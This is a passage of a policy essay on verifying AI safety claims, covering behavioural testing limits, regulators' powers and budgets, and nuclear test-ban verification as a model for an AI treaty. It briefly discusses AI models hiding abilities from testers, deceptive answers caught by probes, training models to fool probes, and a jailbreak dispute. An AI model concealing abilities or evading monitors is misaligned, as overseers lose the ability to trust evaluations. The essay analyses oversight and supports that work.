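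It follows that passing such tests, however many there are, cannot verify that the property is absent.

Two formal papers support the last step. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) argues that behavioural tests can show that a model has at least a certain ability, but cannot set an upper limit on that ability unless the model cooperates. Similarly, a strong chess player can lose on purpose, so a loss doesn't prove that a player is weak. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that when a model adapts to the test, collecting more data of the same kind does not by itself resolve the ambiguity.

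To support the first premise, the position paper surveys 21 laws, guidelines and other instruments. Seventeen are national or international instruments adopted or strengthened since a 2019 baseline, and four are included for comparison. For each, the paper estimates how much access to a model the accepted evidence presupposes and how much independent testers can usually get, and it calls the difference the audit gap. None of the seven main cases gave testers enough access for all its claims. Singapore's AI Verify came closest, because it mostly checks specific properties such as bias and robustness to particular inputs.

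The survey is weaker than the logical argument, because only four of its 21 entries were checked against the original legal texts and some entries rest on inferences about what a law presupposes. For example, California's SB-53 requires developers to publish reports on catastrophic risk and disclose serious incidents. The paper reads this as presupposing that developers can establish the absence of dangerous properties, but a legislature might reasonably want the reports even if developers can't do this. The paper acknowledges that some of the gap may be deliberate, because regulators often ask for a careful process where proof is impossible.

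### Looking inside the model

The paper proposes giving outside testers some access to a model's internals, through the voluntary arrangements under which several organisations already test models before release. The evidence would come from linear probes, activation patching, and a comparison of the model before and after safety training. A linear probe is a simple classifier that looks for a concept in the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. Activation patching replaces some of those numbers with ones from a different input to find which parts of the model cause a behaviour.

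In the proposed pilot, the developer makes a specific claim, such as that its model refuses detailed requests for help in making biological weapons. The testers set the pass marks in advance, then try to reproduce the developer's evidence using a fixed amount of computing. They work inside a protected area of the kind used in confidential computing, so they never receive the model's weights. They publish the outcome even if they fail to reproduce the evidence.

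*Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* cites an encouraging experiment in which probes caught 95 to 99 per cent of deceptive answers, with false alarms on 1 per cent of honest ones. But the paper considers the pilot feasible only for probes and smaller-scale patching on models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The full pilot is not yet feasible on the largest models. A developer could also train a model to produce the internal pattern that the probe detects without making the model any safer.

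The pilot would also not test the hardest claims, because it accepts only claims that testers can decide with a set of examples. Testers can decide this way whether a model refuses a type of request, but not whether it has hidden objectives. Even a successful pilot would therefore mostly strengthen the evidence for narrow claims.

### Rules that tests can support

The best reply to the position paper is to write narrower rules, and the paper accepts that behavioural tests are enough for many of them. Tests are especially good at proving that an ability is present. If testers complete the tasks in 5 per cent of attempts, and other experts confirm the results, the developer can't plausibly argue that the model is unable to help. A rule can then require a response, such as stronger safeguards or a delay in release.

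A clean result shows only that trained testers with ten hours and certain tools succeeded in fewer than 1 per cent of attempts. A regulator can check this by repeating the test. The result does not prove that the model lacks the ability, and the rule should not say that it does.

This modest statement may be nearly enough for a rule about misuse. Such a rule is meant to limit what a criminal could get from the model, and a model that withholds its knowledge from everybody gives a criminal little help, at least while its safeguards hold. Concealment defeats the test mainly when the model treats testers and criminals differently, so it matters a great deal whether the model can tell them apart. A rule against hidden objectives lacks this protection, because the danger comes from the model's own choices in situations that testers may never have tried. The position paper is right about such rules,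 and a legislature should not make release depend on a behavioural test that claims to rule out hidden objectives.

A way to detect concealed abilities could narrow the gap for misuse too. *What Lies Beyond Perception* predicts that adding small random changes to the weights of a model that is concealing an ability should make it answer as it would without the concealment. If experiments confirm this, a tester with access to the weights could check whether a poor score reflects a real lack of ability.

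In the four-way classification, a valid and repeatable test is a precondition for enforcing the rule. Without one, even a regulator with unlimited staff could not prove a breach of a rule that used the phrase "serious help", because the staff would disagree about what it meant. People still have to run the test, and an official still has to act on the result.

### Choosing the threshold

Experiments can estimate how much a model helps, but they cannot determine how much help is acceptable. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, biology experts and people with strong forecasting records considered what it would imply if a future laboratory trial found that AI made novices five times as successful. They associated that result with a doubling in the likelihood of an outbreak caused by people. Better studies could improve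 that estimate, but they would not show whether the model's benefits to medicine justify the extra risk, or who should bear it.

At the invented threshold of 1 per cent, an attacker who makes 300 independent attempts has about a 95 per cent chance of at least one success. The danger could be much lower if the attacker is a novice, who may not be able to tell a good answer from the bad ones. Research can test how well novices can tell them apart. Officials then have to decide whether to set the limit for a lone novice with a free weekend or for a group with a year.

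Published tests already contain such choices, sometimes where readers might mistake them for technical details. Gupta and colleagues chose some of their cut-offs in discussion with experts, including one that applies when 10 per cent of plans receive an expert-level rating for the model's instructions. Expert advice is a sensible starting point, but a microbiologist has no special authority to decide how much risk the public should accept. METR recommends that developers think in advance about which results would trigger safeguards, which also makes it harder to move the threshold after an inconvenient result.

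The baseline needs the same kind of decision. Gupta and colleagues compared their model with a search engine, while Reflection compared its model with another AI model. If every developer may add up to 10 per cent to the help that the latest rival offers, and each adds 9 per cent, the help on offer almost doubles after eight releases without anybody breaking the rule. A legislature could prevent this by fixing the baseline at a certain date, but the rule would eventually block models that give criminals no more help than they could already get elsewhere.

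## Who runs the tests and who acts on a failed one

Suppose testers complete the invented biological-weapons tasks in 5 per cent of attempts, above the 1 per cent limit, and the developer plans to release the model next week. The score alone does not stop the release, so someone has to make the developer respond. The testers also needed the right to test the model before they could get this result.

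| Step | What a tool can take over | What people still have to do | What usually runs short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain access | Let testers use the model without receiving its weights | Oblige the developer to provide it | Authority |
| Run the test | Carry out and record many attempts | Choose the tasks and draw out the model's full ability | Expertise |
| Judge the result | Score answers, calculate the error, flag odd records | Decide whether the evidence shows a violation | Expertise |
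| Order a change | Help to find which safeguard failed | Choose a remedy and impose it | Authority |
| Hear an appeal | Repeat the test with new tasks | Weigh the developer's case and rule on the law | Authority |
| Check compliance | Confirm that the released model is the corrected one | Investigate exceptions and punish evasion | Both |

A repeat test can settle an appeal about the facts within days, but an appeal about the law needs a court or tribunal, which may take longer than the model stays on sale. Similarly, a compliance check can use a hash to show whether the company is serving exactly the model that passed, but even a small update changes the hash, so an official has to decide which updates need a new test.

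### The EU's powers and staff

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU's AI Act against developers of general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task. It acts through its AI Office. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, describes three powers that the office can use in turn:

1. Under Article 91 it can demand technical documents, summaries of training data and reports on a model.
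2. Under Article 92 it can evaluate the model itself if the documents are not enough, or if the Act's panel of independent scientists raises an alert. It can appoint outside experts and demand access to the model, including its source code.
3. Under Article 93 it can require the developer to reduce a risk. In the most serious cases it can restrict the model, withdraw it from the market or recall it.

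The Commission can also impose fines of up to 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The €15 million limit applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million. Christoph puts 3 per cent of turnover at more than €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company. A company can challenge a fine before the EU's Court of Justice, which may cancel, reduce or increase it.

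Many cases may end without a fine. A developer can offer commitments during talks with the office, and the Commission can make them legally binding and close the case. This saves time, but officials have to know enough about the model to recognise an empty promise.

The office has few people who can do that. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports a staff of 145, with 38 in the AI safety team and 34 in regulation and compliance. Splitting the safety team equally among eight large developers would leave fewer than five people for each. *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* (Pisonero Hernández) cites a Commission reply to the European Parliament saying that most of the safety team have technical backgrounds. The Commission has asked for 38 more posts, which depend on the EU's 2027 budget. Christoph cites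 a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommends at least 160 people by 2030 for supervising general-purpose models alone.

The office must also be willing to use its powers. Soares reports that after the Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law, President Trump warned that the EU would pay "a very big price". A better test would make it easier to prove a case against an American developer, but the Commission would still have to risk retaliation.

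### The American order of June 2026

American officials acted much faster and with less preparation. On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order for a voluntary framework, under which developers would give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before release. The order ruled out mandatory licensing and, as Just Security pointed out, cited no statute that could have supported it.

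Ten days later, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from Fable 5, its new model for general use, and Mythos 5, a restricted counterpart. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it withdrew both models for everyone within hours.

Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, thinks the department probably relied on an "is informed" letter, which lets the export agency, BIS, impose a licence requirement at once, without public consultation. BIS had used such letters to block chip sales to China, but the government had never enforced export controls on access to an AI model.

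The two sides disagreed about the evidence. Researchers, reportedly at Amazon, had found a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, said that it could make a cyber weapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or pull the model. Anthropic replied that the jailbreak had revealed a few minor vulnerabilities and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same.

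A published standard could have settled much of this. For instance, a model might fail if testers using it with its safeguards on broke into more than 5 of 100 realistic computer networks. The government could then have run the same test on Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 and released both scores. If both had failed, officials would have had to explain why they restricted only one.

Congress or a court would have to decide whether a foreigner who uses a model over the internet is receiving an export, and no test could have settled the question. Rozenshtein notes that export controls have not traditionally covered such use of American software.

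Anthropic restored Fable 5 on 1 July, after a 19-day shutdown. Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* describes the terms in commerce secretary Howard Lutnick's letter lifting the controls. Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity, and Mythos 5 would go only to approved American organisations. Because the two sides negotiated in private, other developers could not learn from the case what tests their own models would have to pass.

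On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, argues that these steps together amount to licensing, whatever the June order called it.

### A framework that nobody outside can read

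The administration finished its voluntary framework by the start of August and has kept it confidential. Neither the government nor the companies have to release a review's results, or even say that one took place, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. A classified threshold determines which models the framework covers, as RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* explains.

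In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed the choice of models as unknown, along with who can read the framework and whether it stops developers from sharing models with other governments. The Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit, sued for the records and reached an agreement with the government in September. But the administration later declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

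Some secrecy is reasonable, because a full description of the cyber tests could help attackers, and developers could train their models on the tasks. But *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) points out that export rules have for decades included public thresholds, such as key lengths for encryption, while the government has kept its assessment methods classified. The same division would work for AI models. Officials could publish the abilities that trigger a review, the deadline for a decision and the possible outcomes, and keep the test tasks secret.

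The American approach's one real advantage is speed. The letter took effect within hours, whereas the European procedure starts with requests for documents and may include rounds of talks. That difference would matter if a released model were helping people attack hospitals. War on the Rocks argues that the Anthropic case shows the need for the kind of standing review body that the June order avoided. The Center for American Progress would let the president restrict a model temporarily, subject to mandatory disclosure and review by the courts. That seems better, because it keeps the fast response and makes the government produce its evidence soon afterwards.

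### What the testing bodies can and can't do

The Commerce Department has had its own testers throughout. They work at the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which until recently was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). By May 2026 the centre had completed more than 40 assessments, and all five leading American developers had agreed to give it early access to their models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*.

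In June, White House officials told the US AI testing centre to stop publishing its assessments, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reported that in November the centre was still publishing nothing and had no permanent head. The White House had also planned to bring in three of the centre's senior officials, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*.

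The centre receives about $10 million a year. IFP puts the full cost of one technical expert at about $350,000, so that sum would pay for 28 of them and leave nothing for computing. Estimates of what the centre needs are much higher:

| Budget | Amount |
|---|---|
| Regular funding | About $10 million a year |
| IFP's estimate for basic evaluations and standards | $26 million a year |
| Administration's request for fiscal 2027 | $28 million |
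| IFP's estimate for all its assigned tasks | $84 million a year |

The request appears in *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026), a presentation by officials of the centre's parent institute. FedScoop reported that in July Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman, proposed an amendment for $100 million, then withdrew it because nobody could yet tell how much the centre would need.

IFP's larger budget includes $24.6 million for developing evaluations and standards and $13.7 million for running evaluations and following the field. IFP assumes that a finished test can run for many years before it needs a major update, which would free the engineers for other work. That looks optimistic. OpenAI gave up on a programming test within months of recommending it, so the centre may need those engineers to keep building tests permanently.

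Britain spends far more. Its AI Security Institute (AISI) has about £66 million a year, according to Mint's *AI oversight*, and says it has more than 100 technical staff. In its October 2026 budget, the government promised AISI another £120 million, AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported. The same budget set aside £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit to investigate and respond to incidents with rogue AI agents, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments*.

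However, the British institute has relied on developers' cooperation and cannot itself order a company to change a model. A parliamentary committee is now examining how developers work with the institute and whether a proposed cyber security law gives enough protection, according to UK Parliament's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026).

More than 80 researchers will contribute to New York's new state testing programme, with computing power from a $500 million public-private partnership. But Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models* notes that they can study only what companies disclose publicly. A state law will require large developers to publish more from January 2027, but it will not give the programme access to unreleased models.

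More money would help these bodies write tests, run them and interpret the results, because all three tasks depend on scarce experts. Even then, governments have trouble hiring them. U.S. federal pay stops at around $250,000, a fraction of what companies offer even median AI talent, according to the America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*.

Funding would not give the American centre the power to demand a model, order a correction or publish a finding against the White House's wishes. Congress could grant those powers by law. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin thinks an AI bill could probably get the 60 Senate votes it needs to pass, but overriding a presidential veto would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House.

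### Testing a model without receiving it

Three proposals would let a government manage with fewer staff of its own. The most technical uses confidential computing, the hardware protection that keeps a machine's owner from reading what runs on it. Developers do not want to hand over their weights, and testers do not want to reveal their tasks. A protected area can keep both secrets:

1. The developer and the tester agree on a test program and inspect its code.
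2. The developer puts encrypted weights on the machine, and the tester adds encrypted tasks.
3. The hardware attests that the agreed program is running, and each side then releases its key to the protected area.
4. The program runs the test and sends out only the results, with a hash of the model it tested.

OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy software, tried such an arrangement with Anthropic and the British institute. They used GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and public biology questions in place of real secrets. The trial showed that the procedure can work, but nobody had a reason to attack it.

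The main objection is that a fixed program is a poor way to find out what a model can do. Skilled testers read an answer, change their approach and try again. If the developer takes a day to approve each new program, a tester with two working weeks gets ten tries.

One reply is to approve a flexible program once. It could let testers query the model freely and even retrain it inside the protected area, while limiting how much data leaves. If each report can be at most 10 kilobytes, someone would need at least 100 million reports to copy a one-terabyte model out. Studies of a model's inner workings produce far more data, so testers would have to do most of that analysis inside the area.

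The hardware can replace some of the guards, background checks and confidentiality agreements that access would otherwise require, but testers who know what to look for are still needed. The hardware also removes only one of a developer's reasons for refusing access. A company that expects an embarrassing result can still refuse, unless the law allows a penalty for refusing, as EU law now does.

### Licensed private auditors

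A government could also license private firms to do the testing. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, has proposed that the federal government accredit organisations to work inside the leading developers, assess their safety practices and call in federal or state enforcers when a company falls short. She argues that the government cannot verify every model itself and should not try. thezvi quotes the proposal at length in *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing Prior To Frontier Model Releases*.

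This would get round the limit on federal pay, since a private firm can offer market salaries, but it would not create more experts. Christoph describes the pool of independent evaluators qualified to assess frontier models as even thinner than the AI Office's own team, and auditors, governments and developers would all be hiring from it.

A licence would also give auditors a more secure position than outside evaluators have now. The Associated Press reports that Anthropic and OpenAI promote these evaluators' work but can limit their access or do without their evaluations.

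The usual objection is that auditors go easy on the companies that pay them. In an invented example, an audit firm earns $3 million a year from a developer, expects to keep the contract for five more years and would lose it by reporting a failure. An honest report would cost the firm $15 million. If the regulator has a 5 per cent chance of discovering a false pass, the penalty must exceed $300 million to make honesty cheaper. Few audit firms could pay such a fine, so a legislature would do better to remove the financial incentive to hide failures.

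Industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat normally chose and paid the firms that audited their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested an alternative with the regulator. For a randomly chosen group of plants, they assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. Those auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report a false pass, and the plants reduced their pollution. The changes were all made together, so the experiment does not show which mattered most.

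The remedy would probably work less well for AI. Gujarat had hundreds of plants, but there are only a handful of leading AI developers. With, say, three audit firms and five developers, every firm would expect to audit the same developer again, and its auditors might hope for a job with that developer. Pollution is also easier to remeasure than a model's abilities. If two teams get different results from the same model, one may have been better at drawing those abilities out.

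The regulator therefore needs its own testers to repeat a share of the audits. Repeating one in five would take roughly a fifth of the testing staff the regulator would need to run every audit itself, so private auditors are a good partial substitute for public testers. But auditors cannot replace the officials who act on a failed audit. If the agency already has more cases than it can decide, as BIS apparently does, auditors' reports will add to the backlog.

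### Automated compliance

In the third proposal, AI systems do most of the paperwork and checking. The developer's system collects test records and drafts the documents the law requires. The regulator's system compares these documents with the developer's legal duties, looks for contradictions and sends doubtful cases to an official.

The potential time saving is large. The invented rule calls for 300 attempts of up to ten hours each, or up to 3,000 hours in total. One official reviewing all 3,000 hours in real time, seven hours a day for 200 days a year, would need more than two years. Checking only the final answers would be quicker but would miss a lot. Sayash Kapoor, who researches how to evaluate AI agents, told the Associated Press that an agent can book the right flight and still make a huge mistake on the way, which testers will find only by examining every step.

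Some checks can be fully automatic. Taylor (2026), who set up the American testing centre and now runs an AI company, calls for public, standardised testing tools in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*. These would include formal reasoning checks, in which software confirms each step of a logical argument. Formal checks suit claims that can be stated exactly, such as that a program never sends a certain file outside a network. They are little use for judgements such as whether a plan gives a novice serious help with a weapon.

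Early results for less exact work are mixed. In OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro, the AI agents found fewer broken tasks than the software engineers did, so a regulator relying on the agents alone would have viewed the test more favorably.

An agency with too few experts to check a developer may also have too few to check its own software. The danger is greatest if the agency and the developer use the same AI model, because the model may miss its own mistakes when it reads a document it wrote. A developer could also learn what the agency's software misses and write its reports accordingly.

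An agency can measure part of this problem without understanding how the software works. It could hide 100 records of known violations among the records the system checks. If the system flags all 100, the rule of three puts its miss rate for violations of that kind below about 3 per cent. Officials should also read a random sample of the records the system passed, since hidden examples test only for tricks somebody has already thought of. The agency can also buy a second system, based on a different model, and examine the cases where the two disagree.

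This work requires a few very good people, and an agency that dismissed its experts after buying the software could no longer do it. Automated checking can replace most of the hours that officials spend reading, but its value depends on staff who can recognise when it has failed and on an official who will sign the order to withdraw a model and defend that order on appeal.

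## Shortening the time that agreement takes

An official who can order a domestic developer to withdraw a model usually can't give that order to a foreign developer. Limits that cover both developers require an agreement between their governments, which is the last step of the invented plan. That step could be written as the claim "Within 30 months of a clear warning about dangerous AI, the United States and China have ratified limits on training, and inspectors can check them."

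### From a warning to a working agreement

The work has five stages. The lengths below are invented and given in months.

| Stage | Everything in sequence | Monitoring built beforehand | Monitoring and a draft text prepared beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree on the facts | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Negotiate a text | 12 | 12 | 6 |
| Ratify it | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Build the monitoring | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Install it | 6 | 6 | 6 |
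| Total | 63 | 33 | 27 |

Only the last column meets the deadline. Most of the time saved comes from the monitoring, and a draft text alone would only cut the total to 57 months.

The stages can also overlap. If engineers start building the monitoring equipment on the day of the warning, they can work while the diplomats complete the first three stages, which take 27 months. The equipment is ready after 30 months and running after 36. A prepared draft saves no time in this case, because the diplomats would finish in month 21 instead of month 27 but still have to wait until month 30 for the equipment. An early start matters more if the monitoring takes longer to build. If it took the five years that Harack expects, starting on the day of the warning would give a total of 66 months.

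Research can do little to shorten the remaining 27 months. Ratification depends on legislators' calendars and votes. A draft can supply wording, but negotiators still have to settle who gives up what. Installation needs technicians and permission to enter each site, although a device that clips onto existing cables would be quicker to install than one that requires new servers.

The time available may be shorter than any of these totals. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* estimated in late 2025 that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. By then, the governments in the example would have only just agreed on the facts. If both countries paused without enforcement elsewhere, the next developer might take a couple of years to catch up, which is still slightly less than 27 months.

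### The experts of 1958

Scientists spent decades working on how to monitor a nuclear test ban that governments were not ready to sign. The work began in July 1958, when American, British and Soviet experts met in Geneva to work out how to detect secret tests. They soon agreed about explosions in the air and the sea. Underground tests were harder because the only signal that reaches a distant station is a seismic wave, which earthquakes also produce. *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996), on a comprehensive test ban treaty, notes that the experts had data from just one underground nuclear explosion.

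The Soviet delegation proposed 100 to 110 monitoring posts. Two American physicists calculated that a network able to identify most one-kiloton events would need about 650 stations. After seven weeks the conference recommended a British compromise of 160 to 170 posts on land and ten ships. The experts expected this network to identify 90 per cent of earthquakes as strong as a five-kiloton explosion. Inspectors would have to visit the sites of the rest, and the conference did not decide who could order a visit.

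This agreement on the facts lasted less than five months. In January 1959 the Americans presented results from new tests in Nevada, which suggested that the network could do this only for events of about 20 kilotons or more. A US Air Force seismologist told Congress that 100 to 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China would look like five-kiloton explosions. (By the early 1970s, seismologists put the true number at about zero.) Then a physicist at RAND calculated that a bomb set off in a large enough cavity might produce a signal 300 times weaker. The Soviet delegates asked why a country that wanted a treaty was spending money on ways to cheat.

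So research at first made agreement harder, but it also led to a remedy. An American panel asked for about $18 million for seismology, which had been getting about $0.7 million a year in federal support. The government funded the expansion, and part of the money paid for a worldwide network of about 125 standard seismic stations.

The new data soon affected the negotiations. In 1962 seismologists cut their estimate of shallow Soviet earthquakes above magnitude 4 from 600 a year to 170. The United States, which had asked for up to 20 inspections a year on Soviet territory, lowered its request to between eight and ten. Better seismology was only part of the reason, because the Cuban missile crisis of that October had also made both sides more willing to compromise. But Khrushchev would accept only two or three inspections. Richards and Zavales judge that the Senate would probably have rejected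 a comprehensive ban even if the two leaders had agreed on a number.

### The treaty without underground tests

On 2 July 1963 Khrushchev said he would accept a ban limited to nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water. Talks opened in Moscow on 15 July. The negotiators started from a draft the Western side had issued the year before, and by 25 July they had agreed on a nearly identical text. The US Senate approved the treaty in September, and it came into force in October. The treaty has no provisions for monitoring, because each side assumed it could detect such tests from outside the other's territory.

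The most useful way to tell an explosion from an earthquake came just too late. In 1958 the experts had relied on the direction in which the ground first moved. An explosion pushes outwards in every direction, so the ground should first rise at every station, whereas an earthquake should make it first drop at some. In practice, background noise often hides the first movement.

The better method compares body waves, which travel through the Earth's interior, with surface waves, which travel along the ground. An earthquake makes much larger surface waves than an explosion with body waves of the same size. In one comparison from the 1960s, an American test in the Aleutian Islands had a surface-wave magnitude of 3.9, while an earthquake with equally strong body waves would have had about 6.1. Each unit of magnitude is a tenfold difference in wave size, so the explosion's surface waves were about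 160 times smaller than an earthquake's would have been. The gap is usually much narrower. Among events in Nevada, the earthquakes' surface waves were on average about six times larger than the explosions', which was still enough to separate the two groups.

By the late 1960s, according to Richards and Zavales, monitoring met the standard the United States had wanted in 1963. No comprehensive ban followed, and in the three decades after the talks of the early 1960s failed, the nuclear powers carried out more than 1,500 underground tests, or about one a week.

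### A network designed before the treaty

Governments went on sending seismologists to occasional meetings in Geneva. After one in July 1973, two Swedish researchers, Ola Dahlman and Hans Israelsson, concluded that such meetings would lead nowhere without a standing group and a clear mandate. The result was the Group of Scientific Experts, which the disarmament conference in Geneva set up in July 1976, according to *The GSE Story*, an account by one of the group's members (Console 2025). The group drew members from both sides of the Cold War, and its job was to specify a global network of stations, the links between them and the centres that would analyse the data.

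At first analysts read the records by eye and sent their measurements by telex. The group ran its first worldwide trial in 1984. In a second trial, in 1991, stations also sent full recordings to data centres in Canberra, Moscow, Stockholm and the Washington area. A third began in January 1995 as a prototype of the final system, with plans for 58 main stations and 93 auxiliary ones. The 1996 treaty provides for 50 main stations and 120 auxiliary ones, so the negotiators evidently kept much of the group's design. They added networks that detect sound in the air and the oceans, and others that sample the air for radioactive material.

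By then the politics had changed. The United States, Russia, France and Britain had all stopped testing by 1992. Peace and Health Blog's *30 years later the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT)* (2026) recounts that the UN General Assembly voted unanimously for negotiations in November 1993. The negotiations opened in January 1994 and ended in August 1996 without the consensus that the conference's rules required, so supporters took the text to the General Assembly, which adopted it that September. Even with a monitoring design available, the negotiations took about 31 months, compared with 12 in the invented example.

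### What the research changed

The research shaped the treaty's contents and probably saved years once governments wanted a ban. The expert group took 19 years from its first mandate to the prototype. An urgent programme might have taken only a third as long, but even then it would have finished around 2000 if it had started from nothing in 1994.

It is harder to argue that research determined when governments agreed to ban underground tests. Detection had improved by the late 1960s, so a ban should have followed within a few years if poor detection had been the main obstacle in 1963. But governments had other reasons to keep testing. The American military supported the 1963 treaty only on condition that an extensive underground test programme continued, and better seismometers did not change that.

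Some evidence suggests otherwise. A comprehensive ban covers tests of any size, and a 1969 SIPRI study, which Console summarises, found tests below one kiloton difficult to detect, especially if the tester muffled them. Richards, a seismologist whose work had support from several defence research agencies, may also judge 1960s methods more favourably than a sceptical senator would. Woo and Hoell, in *Leveraging the CTBT's verification provisions for promoting entry-into-force*, count doubts about detection among the key reasons the US Senate rejected the completed treaty in 1999.

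Some of the most persuasive evidence that monitoring worked also came late. The United States had paid for a large seismic station in Norway. According to PRIO, the peace research institute in Oslo, nobody could compare the station's data with American and Soviet records of nuclear tests until the Cold War had ended, and the station turned out to have recorded every test in them.

The treaty probably required both that monitoring was already possible and that governments wanted a ban. *WP1595 Report* (2019), the record of a meeting on nuclear disarmament, draws the lesson that technical work is worth pursuing while political progress is stalled. Dahlman, who chaired the expert group from 1983, cites a stronger claim by Britain's Royal Society, that scientific cooperation can help create the political conditions for agreement by building trust. The test ban is only weak evidence for this.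 Soviet and American scientists worked together in the group for most of two decades, but the moratoriums came after the Cold War had eased for reasons much larger than this cooperation.

The treaty has not yet entered into force. It requires ratification by 44 named countries, and The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) lists nine that are missing. The United States, China, Iran, Egypt and Israel have signed but not ratified. India, Pakistan and North Korea have done neither, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. *Unfinished Business*, a history from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, attributes the delay to political and institutional obstacles. One of these was the choice to draft the treaty so that any of the 44 could block it. Since 179 states have joined, a rule requiring any 100, for example, would have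 brought it into force long ago.

The monitoring network works anyway. When North Korea first tested a nuclear weapon in 2006, the network was only partly built and still in test mode. More than 20 of its seismic stations detected the explosion, one of them as far away as South America, and governments had a first automatic analysis in less than two hours, according to *2006 DPRK nuclear test* by the CTBTO, the organisation that runs the network. North Korea, which had never signed the treaty, tested five more times. In terms of the enforcement formula, the chance of detection was close to 1, but the response did not stop the tests.

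Voluntary moratoriums, more than the treaty, now keep countries from testing nuclear weapons, and they look less secure than before. In late 2025 the United States and Russia both threatened to resume testing, and President Trump accused Russia and China of testing already, which they deny. The CTBTO's head, Robert Floyd, says its network can detect even a relatively small nuclear explosion anywhere, according to AP's *Head of organization overseeing nuclear test ban treaty issues warning* (2026). That makes a false accusation easier to answer, but it can't prevent a government from testing openly. A senior Russian diplomat has urged the nuclear powers to keep to their moratoriums and said it would be too optimistic to rule out new tests, according to Digi24's *Avertismentul Moscovei privind testele nucleare*, a Romanian report.

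### Treaty texts written in advance

People have been drafting AI treaties for several years. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) borrowed principles from the treaties on nuclear non-proliferation and chemical weapons. The fullest text comes from the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that expects superhuman AI built with present methods to end in catastrophe. MIRI's *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* explains that members of Congress had asked for concrete proposals, and admits that MIRI's staff are not policy experts.

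The complete version runs to more than fifty pages. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) gives a short informal account of it. The text is specific enough for a government lawyer to mark up:

- Nobody may train a model with more than 10²⁴ operations, and training runs above 10²² need approval and monitoring.
- Nobody may keep more than 16 H100-equivalent chips together outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.
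- An executive council, which starts with the United States and China, governs the agreement and can admit other powers.

MIRI's team adds a commentary that cites precedents from older treaties, and proposes a series of smaller steps, starting with transparency and confidence-building measures. The team concedes that there is no political will for the full agreement, but argues that leaders will need measures ready when they decide to act.

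The ten days in Moscow in 1963 are the best evidence for this argument. But the Soviet Union had rejected the same Western draft in 1962, so the text went unused for almost a year until Khrushchev changed his position. The draft also had only five short articles and no monitoring, and the American and British governments had already approved it. A research institute's text has no such approval, and officials would have to go through its fifty pages line by line. Halving the negotiating time, as the invented example does, is therefore optimistic for an agreement with inspections.

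A draft agreement is most useful for the parts that don't depend on bargaining, such as definitions, inspection procedures and rules for entry into force. The rules for entry into force could also shorten ratification. The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty needed ratification by only its three original parties to take effect, and an AI agreement could likewise take effect once the United States and China had ratified it, with other states joining later.

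The numbers in a draft go out of date. MIRI's team cites an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third every year. If that continues, a limit set today would have to be about 12 times lower after 27 months to stop the same models, and about 320 times lower after 63 months. The 16-chip limit would fall to one or two chips after 27 months and to a small fraction of one chip after 63, so inspectors would have to watch ordinary computers. A slow negotiation can therefore make the agreement impossible to check. The draft would ban the research that drives this trend, but the ban can't slow it until the agreement is in force. Putting the limits in an annex that the council can change quickly is therefore sensible, and the draft does allow for later changes.

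### Agreeing on the facts

A shared risk assessment is meant to shorten the first stage. In it, experts from rival countries write one account of what AI systems can do and how likely they are to cause harm. If governments already had one when the warning came, they would only have to update it. In the example, cutting this stage from six months to three would reduce the total from 27 months to 24.

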